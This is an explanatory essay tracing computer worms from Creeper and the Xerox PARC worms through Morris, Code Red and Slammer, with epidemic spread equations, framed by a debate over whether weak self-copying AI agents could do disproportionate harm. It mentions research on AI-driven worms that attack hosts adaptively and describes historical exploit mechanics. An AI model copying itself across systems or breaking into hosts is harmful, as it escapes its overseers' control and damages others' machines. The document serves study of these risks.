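# Computer worms from Morris to NotPetya, and what they suggest about AI agents that copy themselves

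## What a computer worm is, and the question it raises about weak AI systems

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its author releases it once and doesn't have to break into each machine, because every infected machine can spread it further. The first worms, in the 1970s, were experiments. They became a recurring hazard after 1988, when the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), judges two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, to be plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. Neither could reason about the machines it reached. People who argue about AI safety cite worms because they look like weak programs that did a great deal of harm.

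A worm spreads itself over a network, whereas a virus attaches itself to another program or file and spreads when people move that file. In the 1980s, for example, someone might lend a friend a floppy disk with an infected game on it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because many early worms arrived as email attachments and needed the recipient to open one before they could mail themselves to everyone in that person's address book. Other worms spread without any human action.

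A host is any computer or device on a network that a worm can run on, such as an office PC or a home router. To take over a host, a worm often relies on a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do what the software should forbid. WannaCry used a vulnerability in the part of Windows that shares files between machines. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain control of a host. WannaCry's exploit came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose tools a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it take different skills.

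A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. Microsoft had issued one for the Windows flaw about two months before WannaCry struck, but many owners had not installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. The Windows flaw was a zero-day while the NSA knew of it and Microsoft did not.

The payload is the part of a worm that acts on the host after infection. WannaCry's payload encrypted the owner's files and demanded a ransom. Some worms have no payload. Others leave the files alone and make the host part of a botnet, a set of infected machines that take commands from one controller. The people behind the Storm Worm, for example, used their botnet to flood anti-spam websites with traffic.

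### The four jobs of a worm

Every worm has to find a target, get in, copy itself across and start the copy. If it fails at any of these, it stops spreading from that machine.

Getting into a new computer is usually the hard part for a worm. Computers look up others on their network, send each other files and start programs all day for legitimate reasons, and a worm can use the same functions. To get in, it also needs an exploit, a stolen password, or a person who opens a malicious attachment. An exploit that gives an outsider control of a computer can also start the new copy of the worm.

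The earliest self-copying programs did all four jobs without breaking into anything, because the owners of the machines had agreed to let them in.

### Creeper and the Xerox PARC worms

Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, which the SANS Internet Storm Center dates to 1971. He wrote it to demonstrate a system he was building that would let a program move over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to a less busy computer or to the one that held its data. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another machine with the same operating system (TENEX), transfer itself there along with its files, and carry on. This version moved without copying itself, so it occupied one machine at a time. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as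 well, which made it the first worm by the definition above.

Creeper did no damage. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson said it could have visited at most 28 machines, the number of ARPANET sites that ran TENEX. Their operators were collaborators who had given permission, and Creeper entered through Thomas's system. But Tomlinson saw that a copy could go on replicating and jumping forever if it failed to detect that it had already visited a site. That led him to write Reaper, which travelled the same network and shut down any Creeper it found, though he also said he wrote it purely for the satisfaction of having done it.

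At Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a self-copying program did escape its makers' control. PARC had more than 100 Alto computers on one local network, and many ran only a memory test at night. John Shoch and Jon Hupp wanted to use them as a single large machine. They took the word "worm" from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program runs loose through a network. Their worm was one computation spread over several computers, each running a "segment". Each segment carried a number that set how many machines the worm should occupy. If one segment stopped responding, the others found a replacement.

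The method shows the four jobs clearly. To find a target, a segment started from its own network address and worked upwards, asking each machine whether it was free. Idle Altos ran a memory test that was set to reply that they were. A segment could get in only if the machine accepted its request, because the Alto's design gave nobody a way to take control of a running program from outside. The segment therefore asked the idle machine to restart and load its software over the network from the segment itself. The new machine fetched the worm by ordinary file transfer, then ran code that set local details such as its own address. Shoch and Hupp left out any code that could write to a local disk, so that colleagues could trust the worms near their files. One worm put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another placed wake-up calls by telephone.

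Early on, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines. In the morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one, the worm took the machine within moments, loaded its program and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that its opening code no longer worked. The worm would then always have been short of a segment and kept looking for another host, crashing each one it tried. Some of the machines that might still be running it were in locked rooms. As a precaution, Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, and a single special packet sent across the network ended all worm activity, though about 100 crashed machines remained.

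The harm was slight because anyone could walk up to a dead Alto and restart it, and because Shoch and Hupp had limited the worm beforehand, mainly by leaving out disk code and including a stop packet. The program's weakness did not limit the harm, since the broken worm could never complete itself and so took far more machines than a working one would have. Shoch and Hupp also found other ways for a worm to grow beyond its intended size. If someone disconnected the middle of the network cable, each half of a two-machine worm would treat the other as lost and take over another machine, leaving two worms. They later added a "worm watcher", a program that could shut down any worm that grew past a set size. After the test period their worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

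### The claim that ability limits harm

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking a restaurant table online. The model's weights are the numbers that make it up, usually stored in a file of several gigabytes or more. Inference means running the model to produce output, which needs memory and processing power. An agent that copies itself therefore has to transfer more data and find more computing power than a classic worm, unless the copy can use a model that runs somewhere else.

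The disputed claim is that a failing AI system can do no more harm than its ability allows, so the failures of early, weak systems will do tolerable harm and teach developers how to build stronger ones.

AI companies rely on something close to it. In March 2025, OpenAI argued in *How we think about safety and alignment* that if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. It also wrote, "The more power the AI has, the bigger potential consequences are." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same case on stage a month later, when he described releasing systems and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low" (The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and Power*, 2025).

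OpenAI presented this as a change of mind from the unusual caution it had shown over GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, disputes that history. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025), he says OpenAI was already using the gradual method with GPT-2, which it released in stages, sharing lessons at each one.

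OpenAI and Altman's policy of releasing weak AI systems to see what goes wrong depends on something like a limit to the harm those systems can do, though neither says there is one. If a weak system could fail catastrophically, releasing it for this purpose would not be worth the risk.

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne state a milder version as a premise: the more powerful you expect an AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the result to be. They draw the uncomfortable conclusion that a safety measure that only postpones an AI's first failure does harm, just as chalk that helps a climber get higher makes her fall worse if she is certain to fall. One reply they consider is that people learn from a failure and handle the next one better.

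Their premise concerns what to expect on average, whereas the disputed claim sets a limit on the harm a weak program can do. One weak program that did enormous harm would refute that limit but change the average only slightly.

The second half of the claim, that early failures teach the right lessons, may be false even if the first half is true. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) grants that people can learn from any AI failure they survive. He notes that engineers got the Moon landing right on the first try by practising in less dangerous situations that were similar enough. But weak AI systems may not be similar enough to strong ones. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that people may draw the wrong conclusion. If someone tricked a model into helping cause a disaster, a company might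 decide that the model had been too stupid to spot the trick, and build a smarter one.

### Why both sides cite worms

Worms seem to do harm out of proportion to their ability. A worm's total damage is roughly the number of hosts it reaches multiplied by the damage on each. The number of hosts depends heavily on how many machines share a flaw and how the network connects them, so even a very stupid program can reach a very large number. *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, an article in Gizmodo, uses the Morris worm as a precedent for a disaster caused by narrow AI. *Neural program synthesis is a dangerous technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that self-replicating systems "don't need anything like 'general intelligence' to pose a huge threat". However, that post is about programs that keep rewriting themselves, which most of the famous worms did not do.

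*You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Morris, WannaCry and several others as evidence that self-spreading code is hard to eliminate once it is released. WannaCry is an awkward example because its code contained an accidental kill switch, which halted the attack after seven hours.

That kill switch supports the more reassuring reading, and Halstead and Righetti provide much of the other evidence for it. From 1998 to 2005, lone hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of machines. Security then improved, such attacks became much harder, and the recent major ones have come from states. The main obstacle now is getting into the machines. Exploits that work on widely used software without any action by the user are scarce and hard to make, and WannaCry and NotPetya had theirs only because the NSA's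 tools had leaked. On this reading, people learned from the early worms at a tolerable level of damage, and the later worms did harm in proportion to human ability rather than the ability of the programs themselves.

The same study gives reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Nobody planned for the kill switch to stop WannaCry, and the makers of NotPetya had tried to confine its damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that modest changes to the code could have made both worms far more damaging.

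They also restrict their study to worms that cannot adapt their own code after release. A person has to supply the skill these worms need to break in before releasing them. An AI worm uses a language model to decide how to attack each host, so the program itself supplies some of that skill. Researchers described one in a June 2026 paper that the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed in *AI Worm* (2026). Such a worm cannot spread without a model running somewhere.

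## How the Morris worm copied itself, and why it copied too often

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell when he released his worm on 2 November 1988. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly for research. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal ruling in his criminal case, he wanted to show how weak the security of these networks was. He meant the worm to spread widely without being noticed, so he designed it to use little of a computer's time. It had no payload, but it still brought computers at many American research centres to a halt because far too many copies ran on each one.

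Programmers at several universities reverse-engineered the worm within days, and two of their accounts are the main sources on how it worked. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) compares three reconstructions of the code. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) describes what Eichin and Rochlis's team at MIT did and found.

### Four ways into a machine

The worm ran on Sun-3 and VAX computers that used a version of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. It got in through flaws in two common programs, through weak passwords, and through settings that let users on one machine log in to another without a password.

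One flaw was in finger, a service that let people look up a user's full name or phone number over the network. The program copied each request into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. The worm sent a 536-byte request, which was too long, and the excess overwrote the address that told the computer where to continue when it had finished reading. The new address pointed to instructions inside the request, and those instructions gave the worm a command line on the machine. Morris had written this attack, known as a buffer overflow, only for the VAX, so on a Sun the finger program crashed.

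The other flaw was in sendmail, the program that delivered email. Its debug option, meant for testers, let the sender of a message name a command instead of a person as the recipient. The receiving machine then ran the command with the message as its input. Several people had told Berkeley that its software came with this option on, but Eichin and Rochlis found it still on in Berkeley's next release and in Sun's versions.

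The worm guessed passwords using a file that anyone on a Unix machine could read, which held every user's password in scrambled form. It scrambled its guesses the same way and looked for a match, so the security logs showed no failed logins. It tried an empty password, then variations on the user's names, then 432 words it carried, and finally the machine's spelling dictionary of about 24,000 words. Spafford cites earlier work suggesting that the simplest guesses could open up to 30% of accounts where users were careless.

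One cracked password could open several machines. The worm searched the user's files for the names of other computers where that person had an account, and tried the same password there. Many machines also kept lists of trusted computers whose users could log in without a password, and the worm used these lists too. At MIT's Statistics Center, it got into one workstation through a guest account with a weak password and spread to every computer in the centre. Staff repeatedly removed it, but their machines kept reinfecting one another.

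The worm also used the lists of trusted machines to find new targets. It found others in each computer's table of network routes, and attacked the gateways between networks first. It also contained code for trying random addresses, but the MIT team never saw that code work.

Whichever way it got in, the worm sent over a short program that the MIT team called the "grappling hook". The target machine compiled and ran the hook, which connected back to the attacking machine and fetched three files: a Sun version of the worm, a VAX version, and the hook's own source code for use on the next victim. The attacking copy started one version and, if that failed, the other. Once running, the new copy deleted its files from the disk and took the name of an ordinary Unix command program. Every few minutes it replaced itself with a fresh process, so that no process appeared to have been running for long.

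### The one-in-seven rule

Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so each new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even determined which one quit. But Morris worried that administrators would stop the worm by running a fake copy that always won, so he made about one in seven new copies skip the check. Spafford calls these copies "immortal" because they never again took part in the process that made extra copies quit.

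The Second Circuit gives a slightly different account, in which the worm queried a computer to see whether it already had a copy, and copied itself anyway every seventh time the response was yes. Both studies of the code found that the new copy made the check after it had started running, and that it skipped the check at random. So even a copy that was going to quit had already used some of the machine's time.

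The rule could overload a host if new copies arrived often enough. Suppose one copy is running and a new one arrives each day, which is an invented rate. Morris expected people to restart their computers every week or two, which would remove every copy. In two weeks 14 new copies would arrive and about two would skip the check, leaving three copies running, which would probably do little harm.

Suppose a new copy arrives every six minutes. In seven hours, 70 arrive. About 60 check for an existing copy, and one of the two quits each time, so those 60 don't raise the total. The other ten skip the check and stay, so the host now has 11 copies. Eichin and Rochlis thought a machine might spread the worm roughly in proportion to the number of copies on it. If the neighbouring machines had also gone from one copy each to ten, new copies would arrive ten times as often, and the next ten permanent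 ones would take only 42 minutes. Letting a smaller share of copies skip the check, such as one in 70, would have delayed the overload but not prevented it.

Copies of the worm kept arriving at infected machines because they did not share their lists of the machines they had infected. Each new copy started with an empty list, so several copies could attack the same machine. After 12 hours, a copy also deleted the infected machines from its list and could then attack them again.

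The one-in-seven rule was only one cause of the overload. A copy that lost the draw kept running until it had collected a list of targets and tried many passwords. If several copies started within a few seconds, only one could become the copy that answered later checks, and the rest ran indefinitely. A slow machine could also miss the time limit for exchanging numbers, in which case the new copy kept running, so overload made further overload more likely. Neither study measured how many of the surplus copies came from the rule and how many from these bugs, so the usual explanation, that one badly chosen number caused the damage, is probably too simple.

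Spafford also suggested that copies could multiply exponentially on a local network, because a routine for attacking nearby machines ran so often. But he and the MIT team both found a mistake in the routine that seems to have stopped it from infecting anything.

Some machines failed completely when they ran out of memory or could not start more processes. Computers of other makes slowed down too, because they compiled the grappling hook even though they could not run the worm.

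Spafford judged the code mediocre and thought a more experienced or less hurried programmer could have made the worm much more virulent. But the sloppy code also caused most of the trouble, much as a broken copy had at Xerox PARC. Eichin and Rochlis add that reinfection defeated the worm, because the overload led people to notice it. A version with a working check for existing copies would probably have stalled fewer machines and stayed hidden longer.

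### Where the figure of 6,000 machines came from

Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 computers. The number comes from a television interview on the evening of 3 November, when two MIT staff members told a Boston news crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps 10% of MIT's own 2,000 were infected. Their colleagues Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 hosts. Some explained the calculation, while others reported only that at least 6,000 machines had been hit.

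Nobody made an official count. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, notes that other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. It also cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet and estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 machines were infected. That estimate seems better because it at least draws on more than one site, though GAO gives no details of the survey. It would mean that the worm reached about 2% to 5% of the internet.

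The cost is even less certain. The same researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time. *Viruses* (Zalud, 1989), a trade magazine article, put the cost at $96 million for 6,200 computers. That is about $15,500 per machine, which is hard to believe for a worm that destroyed nothing.

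### How programmers stopped it

Stanford noticed the worm at about 9pm Eastern time on 2 November, and Berkeley at 11pm. At MIT's Media Lab, staff took it for a runaway program of their own, shut it down and went out to dinner. They later realised it was arriving by email.

By then Morris had seen that the worm was spreading much faster than he expected, and he contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34am, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning that explained how to block the worm. It mentioned the finger flaw, which hardly anyone else knew about yet. But the message had to pass through a mail relay that was down for most of the crisis, and the MIT team did not see it until Saturday. Many sites had switched off their email to keep the worm out, so they could not receive the instructions for removing it.

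Keith Bostic at Berkeley posted the first fix at 5:58am. It turned off sendmail's debug option, and he also advised people to rename their compilers so the worm could not build itself. The fix did not close the hole in finger. Another Berkeley programmer worked out the finger attack at about 8am and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. At about 6pm, staff at MIT saw the worm running on a machine they had thought was safe because its debug option was off. The worm was running under a user name that only the finger service used. One of them guessed that it was overflowing finger's memory, and wrote a harmless attack that sent back the word "Bozo!" to prove it. Bostic posted a repaired version of finger that night.

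Meanwhile the teams were turning the worm's machine code back into readable code. The MIT group divided the program's routines among themselves and worked through the night, mostly by hand. They also ran the worm on a computer behind a filter and watched what it tried to attack. Before dawn on Friday they exchanged code with Berkeley, and that morning they could say that the worm did not destroy data and contained nothing set to go off later. Bostic then published fixes for some of the worm's own bugs as a joke.

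Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release. GAO found that some had still not reconnected to the internet almost a month later, and that several software makers reportedly took more than a month to supply patches.

The worm did not damage files because Morris had not written code to do so. Experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without being noticed. The MIT and Berkeley teams therefore kept their reconstructed code private. Eichin and Rochlis feared that someone would add "a new, destructive line or two" and release it again. Spafford thought secrecy could only delay this, and by 8 December he knew of at least 11 reconstructions.

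### CERT and the conviction

During the outbreak, nobody was in charge of security for the internet as a whole. People phoned colleagues they knew, and some sites received conflicting advice. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site and struggled to tell which fix to trust.

In mid-November 1988, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to coordinate responses to future attacks and pass on information about vulnerabilities and patches. CERT began with five people at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call. It could recommend action but not order it. GAO thought this was not enough and called for a group of federal agencies to set security policy for the whole internet.

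GAO also doubted that prosecutors could easily convict a worm's author. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorization if doing so caused losses of $1,000 or more, but nobody had yet tested it on a case like this. A jury convicted Morris under the act, and in May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

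On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove that he meant to cause the losses. The Second Circuit disagreed, because an earlier version of the law had required a guilty state of mind for both the access and the damage, whereas the 1986 version mentioned intent only for the access. Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had used sendmail and finger to break in, not to send mail or look people up, and that his worm had guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. It upheld his conviction, even though he had tried to prevent the overload.

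## How fast a worm can spread

The Morris worm looked for targets in lists stored on each machine it infected. So few internet addresses were in use in 1988 that random guesses would nearly always have missed. By 2001 enough computers were online for a worm to pick addresses at random. Most guesses still hit nothing, but random guessing makes a worm's speed easy to calculate because every copy searches in the same way. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the standard equation for epidemic growth to Code Red, a worm that spread in the summer of 2001.

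### The growth equation

Let N be the number of vulnerable hosts on the internet and a the share of them that the worm has infected, so that a runs from 0 to 1. Let K be the number of new hosts that each infected host reaches per hour at the start, when nearly every vulnerable host it finds is still uninfected. Later on, some of the hosts it finds already have the worm, and those attempts add nothing. Only a share (1 − a) of its finds are new, so each copy infects K(1 − a) hosts per hour. There are N × a copies, so together they infect N × a × K(1 − a) hosts per hour. Dividing by N gives the rate at which the infected share grows:

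da/dt = K a(1 − a)

The solution is

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where t is the time, e is about 2.718, and T is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable hosts. Plotted against time, this is an S-shaped curve known as the logistic curve. Well before T, the infected share grows exponentially. Well after T it flattens out close to 1. This is saturation, the stage at which a worm slows down because it has already infected most of the vulnerable hosts.

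The doubling time is how long the number of infected hosts takes to double while most vulnerable hosts are still uninfected. In this model it is ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. This is shorter than 1/K, the average time a copy takes to infect one more host, because new copies start infecting hosts before that time is up, as with compound interest.

K depends on how fast each copy guesses and how often a guess succeeds. An internet address was a 32-bit number, so there were 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. A random guess therefore hits a vulnerable host with probability N/2^32. If each copy tries r addresses per second, then, as Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, set out,

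K = r × N / 2^32

per second. Doubling the number of vulnerable hosts has the same effect as doubling the scanning rate. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver simulated a worm that tried 10 addresses per second among 300,000 vulnerable hosts. The formula gives a K of about 2.5 per hour, and their simulation matched the curve for 2.6. Nothing in the formula measures how sophisticated the program is.

The equation assumes that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak, that every copy scans at the same constant rate, and that firewalls don't block the worm. It also describes an average outbreak, and a worm whose first few guesses happen to hit vulnerable machines can spread much faster. In 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, Moore and colleagues found that it had infected an average of 55% of vulnerable hosts after four hours, but they had to allow for up to 80% to cover 95 out of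 100 outbreaks.

### Code Red

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security firm eEye announced the vulnerability on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July. It spread slowly because a programming mistake started its random number generator from the same value on every machine, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order.

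A corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that it infected 359,104 hosts in less than 14 hours, with a peak of about 2,000 new infections per minute. They counted the hosts mainly by watching a block of addresses that made up 1/256 of the internet and contained no vulnerable machines. Each copy of the worm chose addresses at random, so almost any infected host would soon try one in the block.

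Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted the equation to the number of scans arriving at one site and got a K of 1.8 per hour, which is a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Starting from a single host, a worm with this K would need about seven hours to infect half of 359,000 machines, and a little over two and a half more to reach 99%. This is a good match for such a simple equation, since their fit puts the worm's actual halfway point just before 17:00 UTC, about seven hours after it started.

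Calculating K from the scanning rate gives a worse match. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes per second from each infected host. With 359,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula then gives a K of 3.3 per hour, nearly twice the fitted value. One likely reason is that not all of those hosts were switched on at once. Another may be that some probes were repeat attempts at the same address. Each copy ran 99 parallel searches, and Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) note in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* that a search that got no reply waited 21 seconds before moving on. If every search waited that long, a copy would try only about five new addresses per second.

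During the August outbreak, the number of infected machines rose at about 8am local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, which suggests that many were office computers rather than dedicated web servers. Their users probably did not know that the machines were running IIS, so they had little reason to install a patch for it.

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to stop on the 20th of each month and flood the White House website with traffic instead. It started spreading again on 1 August. The program had not changed, but K was only about 0.7 per hour this time, so Staniford, Paxson and Weaver inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines.

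A direct survey suggests this was too optimistic. Every day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues picked at random 10,000 of the hosts infected on 19 July and tested whether they had the patch. The patched share rose by about 1.5% a day until the end of July, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return. It had reached only 32% when the worm came back, and then climbed to 64%. So patching explains perhaps half of the fall in K. Some internet providers had also begun blocking the worm's traffic, which may account for some of the rest.

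### When an outbreak dies out

To include cleaning, let s be the share of the original vulnerable hosts that are still uninfected and unpatched, and let g be the rate at which people remove the worm from infected hosts and patch them. If a now stands for the share that is currently infected, the equation becomes

da/dt = K a s − g a = a(K s − g)

The number of infected hosts grows only while K s is greater than g, which means that each copy infects more than one new host, on average, before someone removes it. If K s is below g when the worm is released, the outbreak dies out. Patching uninfected machines lowers s, and cleaning infected ones faster raises g. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) derives a similar threshold from traces of WannaCry, and *AgentWorm* (2026) applies one to attacks that spread between AI agents.

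This condition would have been hard to meet for Code Red. With a K of 1.8 per hour and no patching beforehand, owners would have had to clean each infected machine within 33 minutes on average to stop the worm from growing. If they had taken a day instead, g would have been 1/24 per hour, and K s would have been below g only if s were below about 2.3%, so about 98% of vulnerable machines would have needed the patch before the worm arrived. Patching half of them would have lengthened the doubling time from about 23 minutes to about 46.

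Rebooting a machine removed Code Red from memory but did not fix the vulnerability. On 19 July the worm was scanning so heavily that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

People may still have slowed Code Red on the first day by patching and disconnecting machines. From the simple equation, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver concluded that the worm had infected nearly all susceptible servers by 19:00 UTC. Zou and colleagues estimate that it had infected only about 60% by then. Their model accounts for these efforts and for the worm's own traffic overloading routers and slowing its scanning.

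Their best evidence is that the number of scans fell in the last few hours before midnight. The simple equation cannot produce a fall because it assumes infected hosts never stop scanning. But they chose several of their model's parameters to match the same data, so the 60% is a rough estimate. They also cite more than 150,000 infected hosts that had stopped scanning before midnight, but Moore and colleagues found that most hosts that stopped did so in the last hour, and attribute this to the worm's timer. Both models predict nearly the same initial speed and differ mainly in how much of the vulnerable population the worm would eventually reach.

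### SQL Slammer

On 25 January 2003, shortly before 05:30 UTC, a worm called SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began attacking Microsoft's SQL Server database software. It used a buffer overflow for which Microsoft had issued a patch in 2002. The program was 376 bytes long. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 hosts, and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

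Slammer was so much faster than Code Red because it did not wait for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address before it could attack, so it spent most of its search time waiting for machines that were slow to answer or did not exist. Slammer's entire code, including its exploit, fitted into one 404-byte packet. It sent this packet over a protocol that needs no connection, so each copy could send packets as fast as its internet link allowed. Early on, the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses per second, and the fastest one observed tried 26,000. Slammer had perhaps a fifth as many vulnerable hosts to find as Code Red, but it searched several hundred times faster.

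The published figures for Slammer do not quite fit the logistic model. Moore, Paxson and colleagues give a K of about 7 per minute and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. But a K of 7 per minute implies a doubling time of about 6 seconds, while 8.5 seconds is 1/K, the time an average copy takes to infect one new host. Their doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red also looks like 1/K, for a K of 1.6 per hour. If the number of hosts infected by Slammer did double every 8.5 seconds, K was about 4.9 per minute. The scanning rate gives a third estimate. At 4,000 addresses per second, with 75,000 vulnerable hosts, K would be 4.2 per minute and the doubling time 10 seconds. The true number of vulnerable hosts was probably higher, which would shorten the doubling time. So the doubling time was somewhere between 6 and 10 seconds.

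The table shows how long each worm would need, starting from one infected host, according to the simple equation and assuming the 8.5-second figure is accurate.

| Share of vulnerable hosts infected | Code Red (K = 1.8 per hour) | Slammer (K = 4.9 per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| 10% | 5.9 hours | 1.8 minutes |
| 50% | 7.1 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| 90% | 8.3 hours | 2.7 minutes |
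| 99% | 9.7 hours | 3.2 minutes |

Both worms spend about half of the time to 90% infecting the first 1% of hosts, when there is least to notice.

Slammer followed the curve at first and then fell behind it, because it filled the network with its own packets. An organisation's computers usually share one link to the internet, and a single infected server could use all of it, so a second one on the same link added little. Some networks shut down under the load. After about three minutes, the worm's total scanning rate levelled off at roughly 55 million addresses per second. If 75,000 copies had kept up the early average of 4,000 each, the total would have been 300 million.

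The congestion also caused most of the damage. Slammer had no payload, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines at Bank of America and trouble with the data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. It attributes most of the disruption to infected machines flooding their own local networks, which cut off every other computer on the same link. The Morris worm had also done its harm by using up resources.

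Slammer's author also made two errors in the random number generator, so any one copy could reach only part of the internet. A similar mistake had caused Code Red's first version to fail, but Slammer's copies started from different values, so together they covered nearly the whole internet. The errors mainly hampered the researchers, who could not be sure that every infected host would eventually scan the addresses they were watching. This is partly why they give 75,000 as the minimum number of infected hosts.

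### How much faster a worm could be

Six months before Slammer, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver argued that much faster worms were possible. Their simulated "Warhol worm", named after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame, infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable hosts in roughly 15 minutes. They also calculated that a "flash worm", whose author had done more preparation, could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in less than 30 seconds.

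Slammer confirmed the first prediction, though with a different design. Staniford said that it "pretty much achieved" the speed of a Warhol worm, and that he had not imagined a worm could be as small as 376 bytes, according to IT World Canada. In 2004 he and three colleagues revised the second prediction. In a simulation, a flash version of Slammer infected 95% of a million vulnerable hosts in 510 milliseconds, according to their paper's abstract, quoted in the blog post *The math behind Flash Worms*.

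These are theoretical results. The 2002 simulation let every machine reach every other one without congestion, but Slammer ran into congestion. The 2004 simulation deserves more weight because it used measured network delays and packet delivery rates, but it also assumed that the worm's author knew where every vulnerable machine was. A real attempt would probably have been slower, though it could be many times slower and still finish within a minute.

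### How much time people have to respond

In 1988, the first fix for the Morris worm came about nine hours after Stanford noticed the worm, and it still helped. After nine hours, Code Red had infected most of the machines it would ever reach. Many sites began to block Slammer's packets within an hour, which Moore and colleagues consider a quick response. Blocking the packets relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost all the machines it would ever infect.

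*Internet Quarantine* simulates a system that detects a worm and then blocks every packet that matches it. If every host on the internet takes part, the system can hold a worm like Code Red to 1% of vulnerable hosts as long as it reacts within two hours. For a worm that tries 1,000 addresses per second in the same population, it must react within two minutes. Slammer had fewer vulnerable hosts but scanned faster. By the formula for K, it was equivalent to a worm trying about 830 addresses per second in Code Red's population, so defenders would have had little more than two minutes. The same study judged from Code Red that administrators could not routinely act in less than a day.

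Even an instant reaction would not be enough if some networks did not take part. When only the 100 largest networks did the blocking, a worm that tried 100 addresses per second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable hosts, however fast those networks reacted. It kept spreading along the few routes they did not cover.

This is a strong argument for automatic defences, but they can also do harm. Slammer was unusually easy to block because its packets were distinctive and went to a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few essential services used. But Code Red used the same port as ordinary web traffic, so a system that blocked that port at the first sign of a worm would take websites offline, possibly because of a false alarm.

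Because Slammer kept scanning, people could at least see which machines to clean. Moore, Paxson and colleagues point out that a worm could stop scanning once it had infected every vulnerable host and wait. If Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, they think it would have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and some owners might never have found out that their machines were infected.

Slower worms give people more time to act. The AI worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) took seven days to reach about 20 of the 33 hosts on a test network. People can usefully act against a worm as fast as Slammer only before it is released or after it has finished spreading. Before Slammer's release, administrators had about six months to install the patch that would have stopped it.

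## Email worms that spread because people opened them

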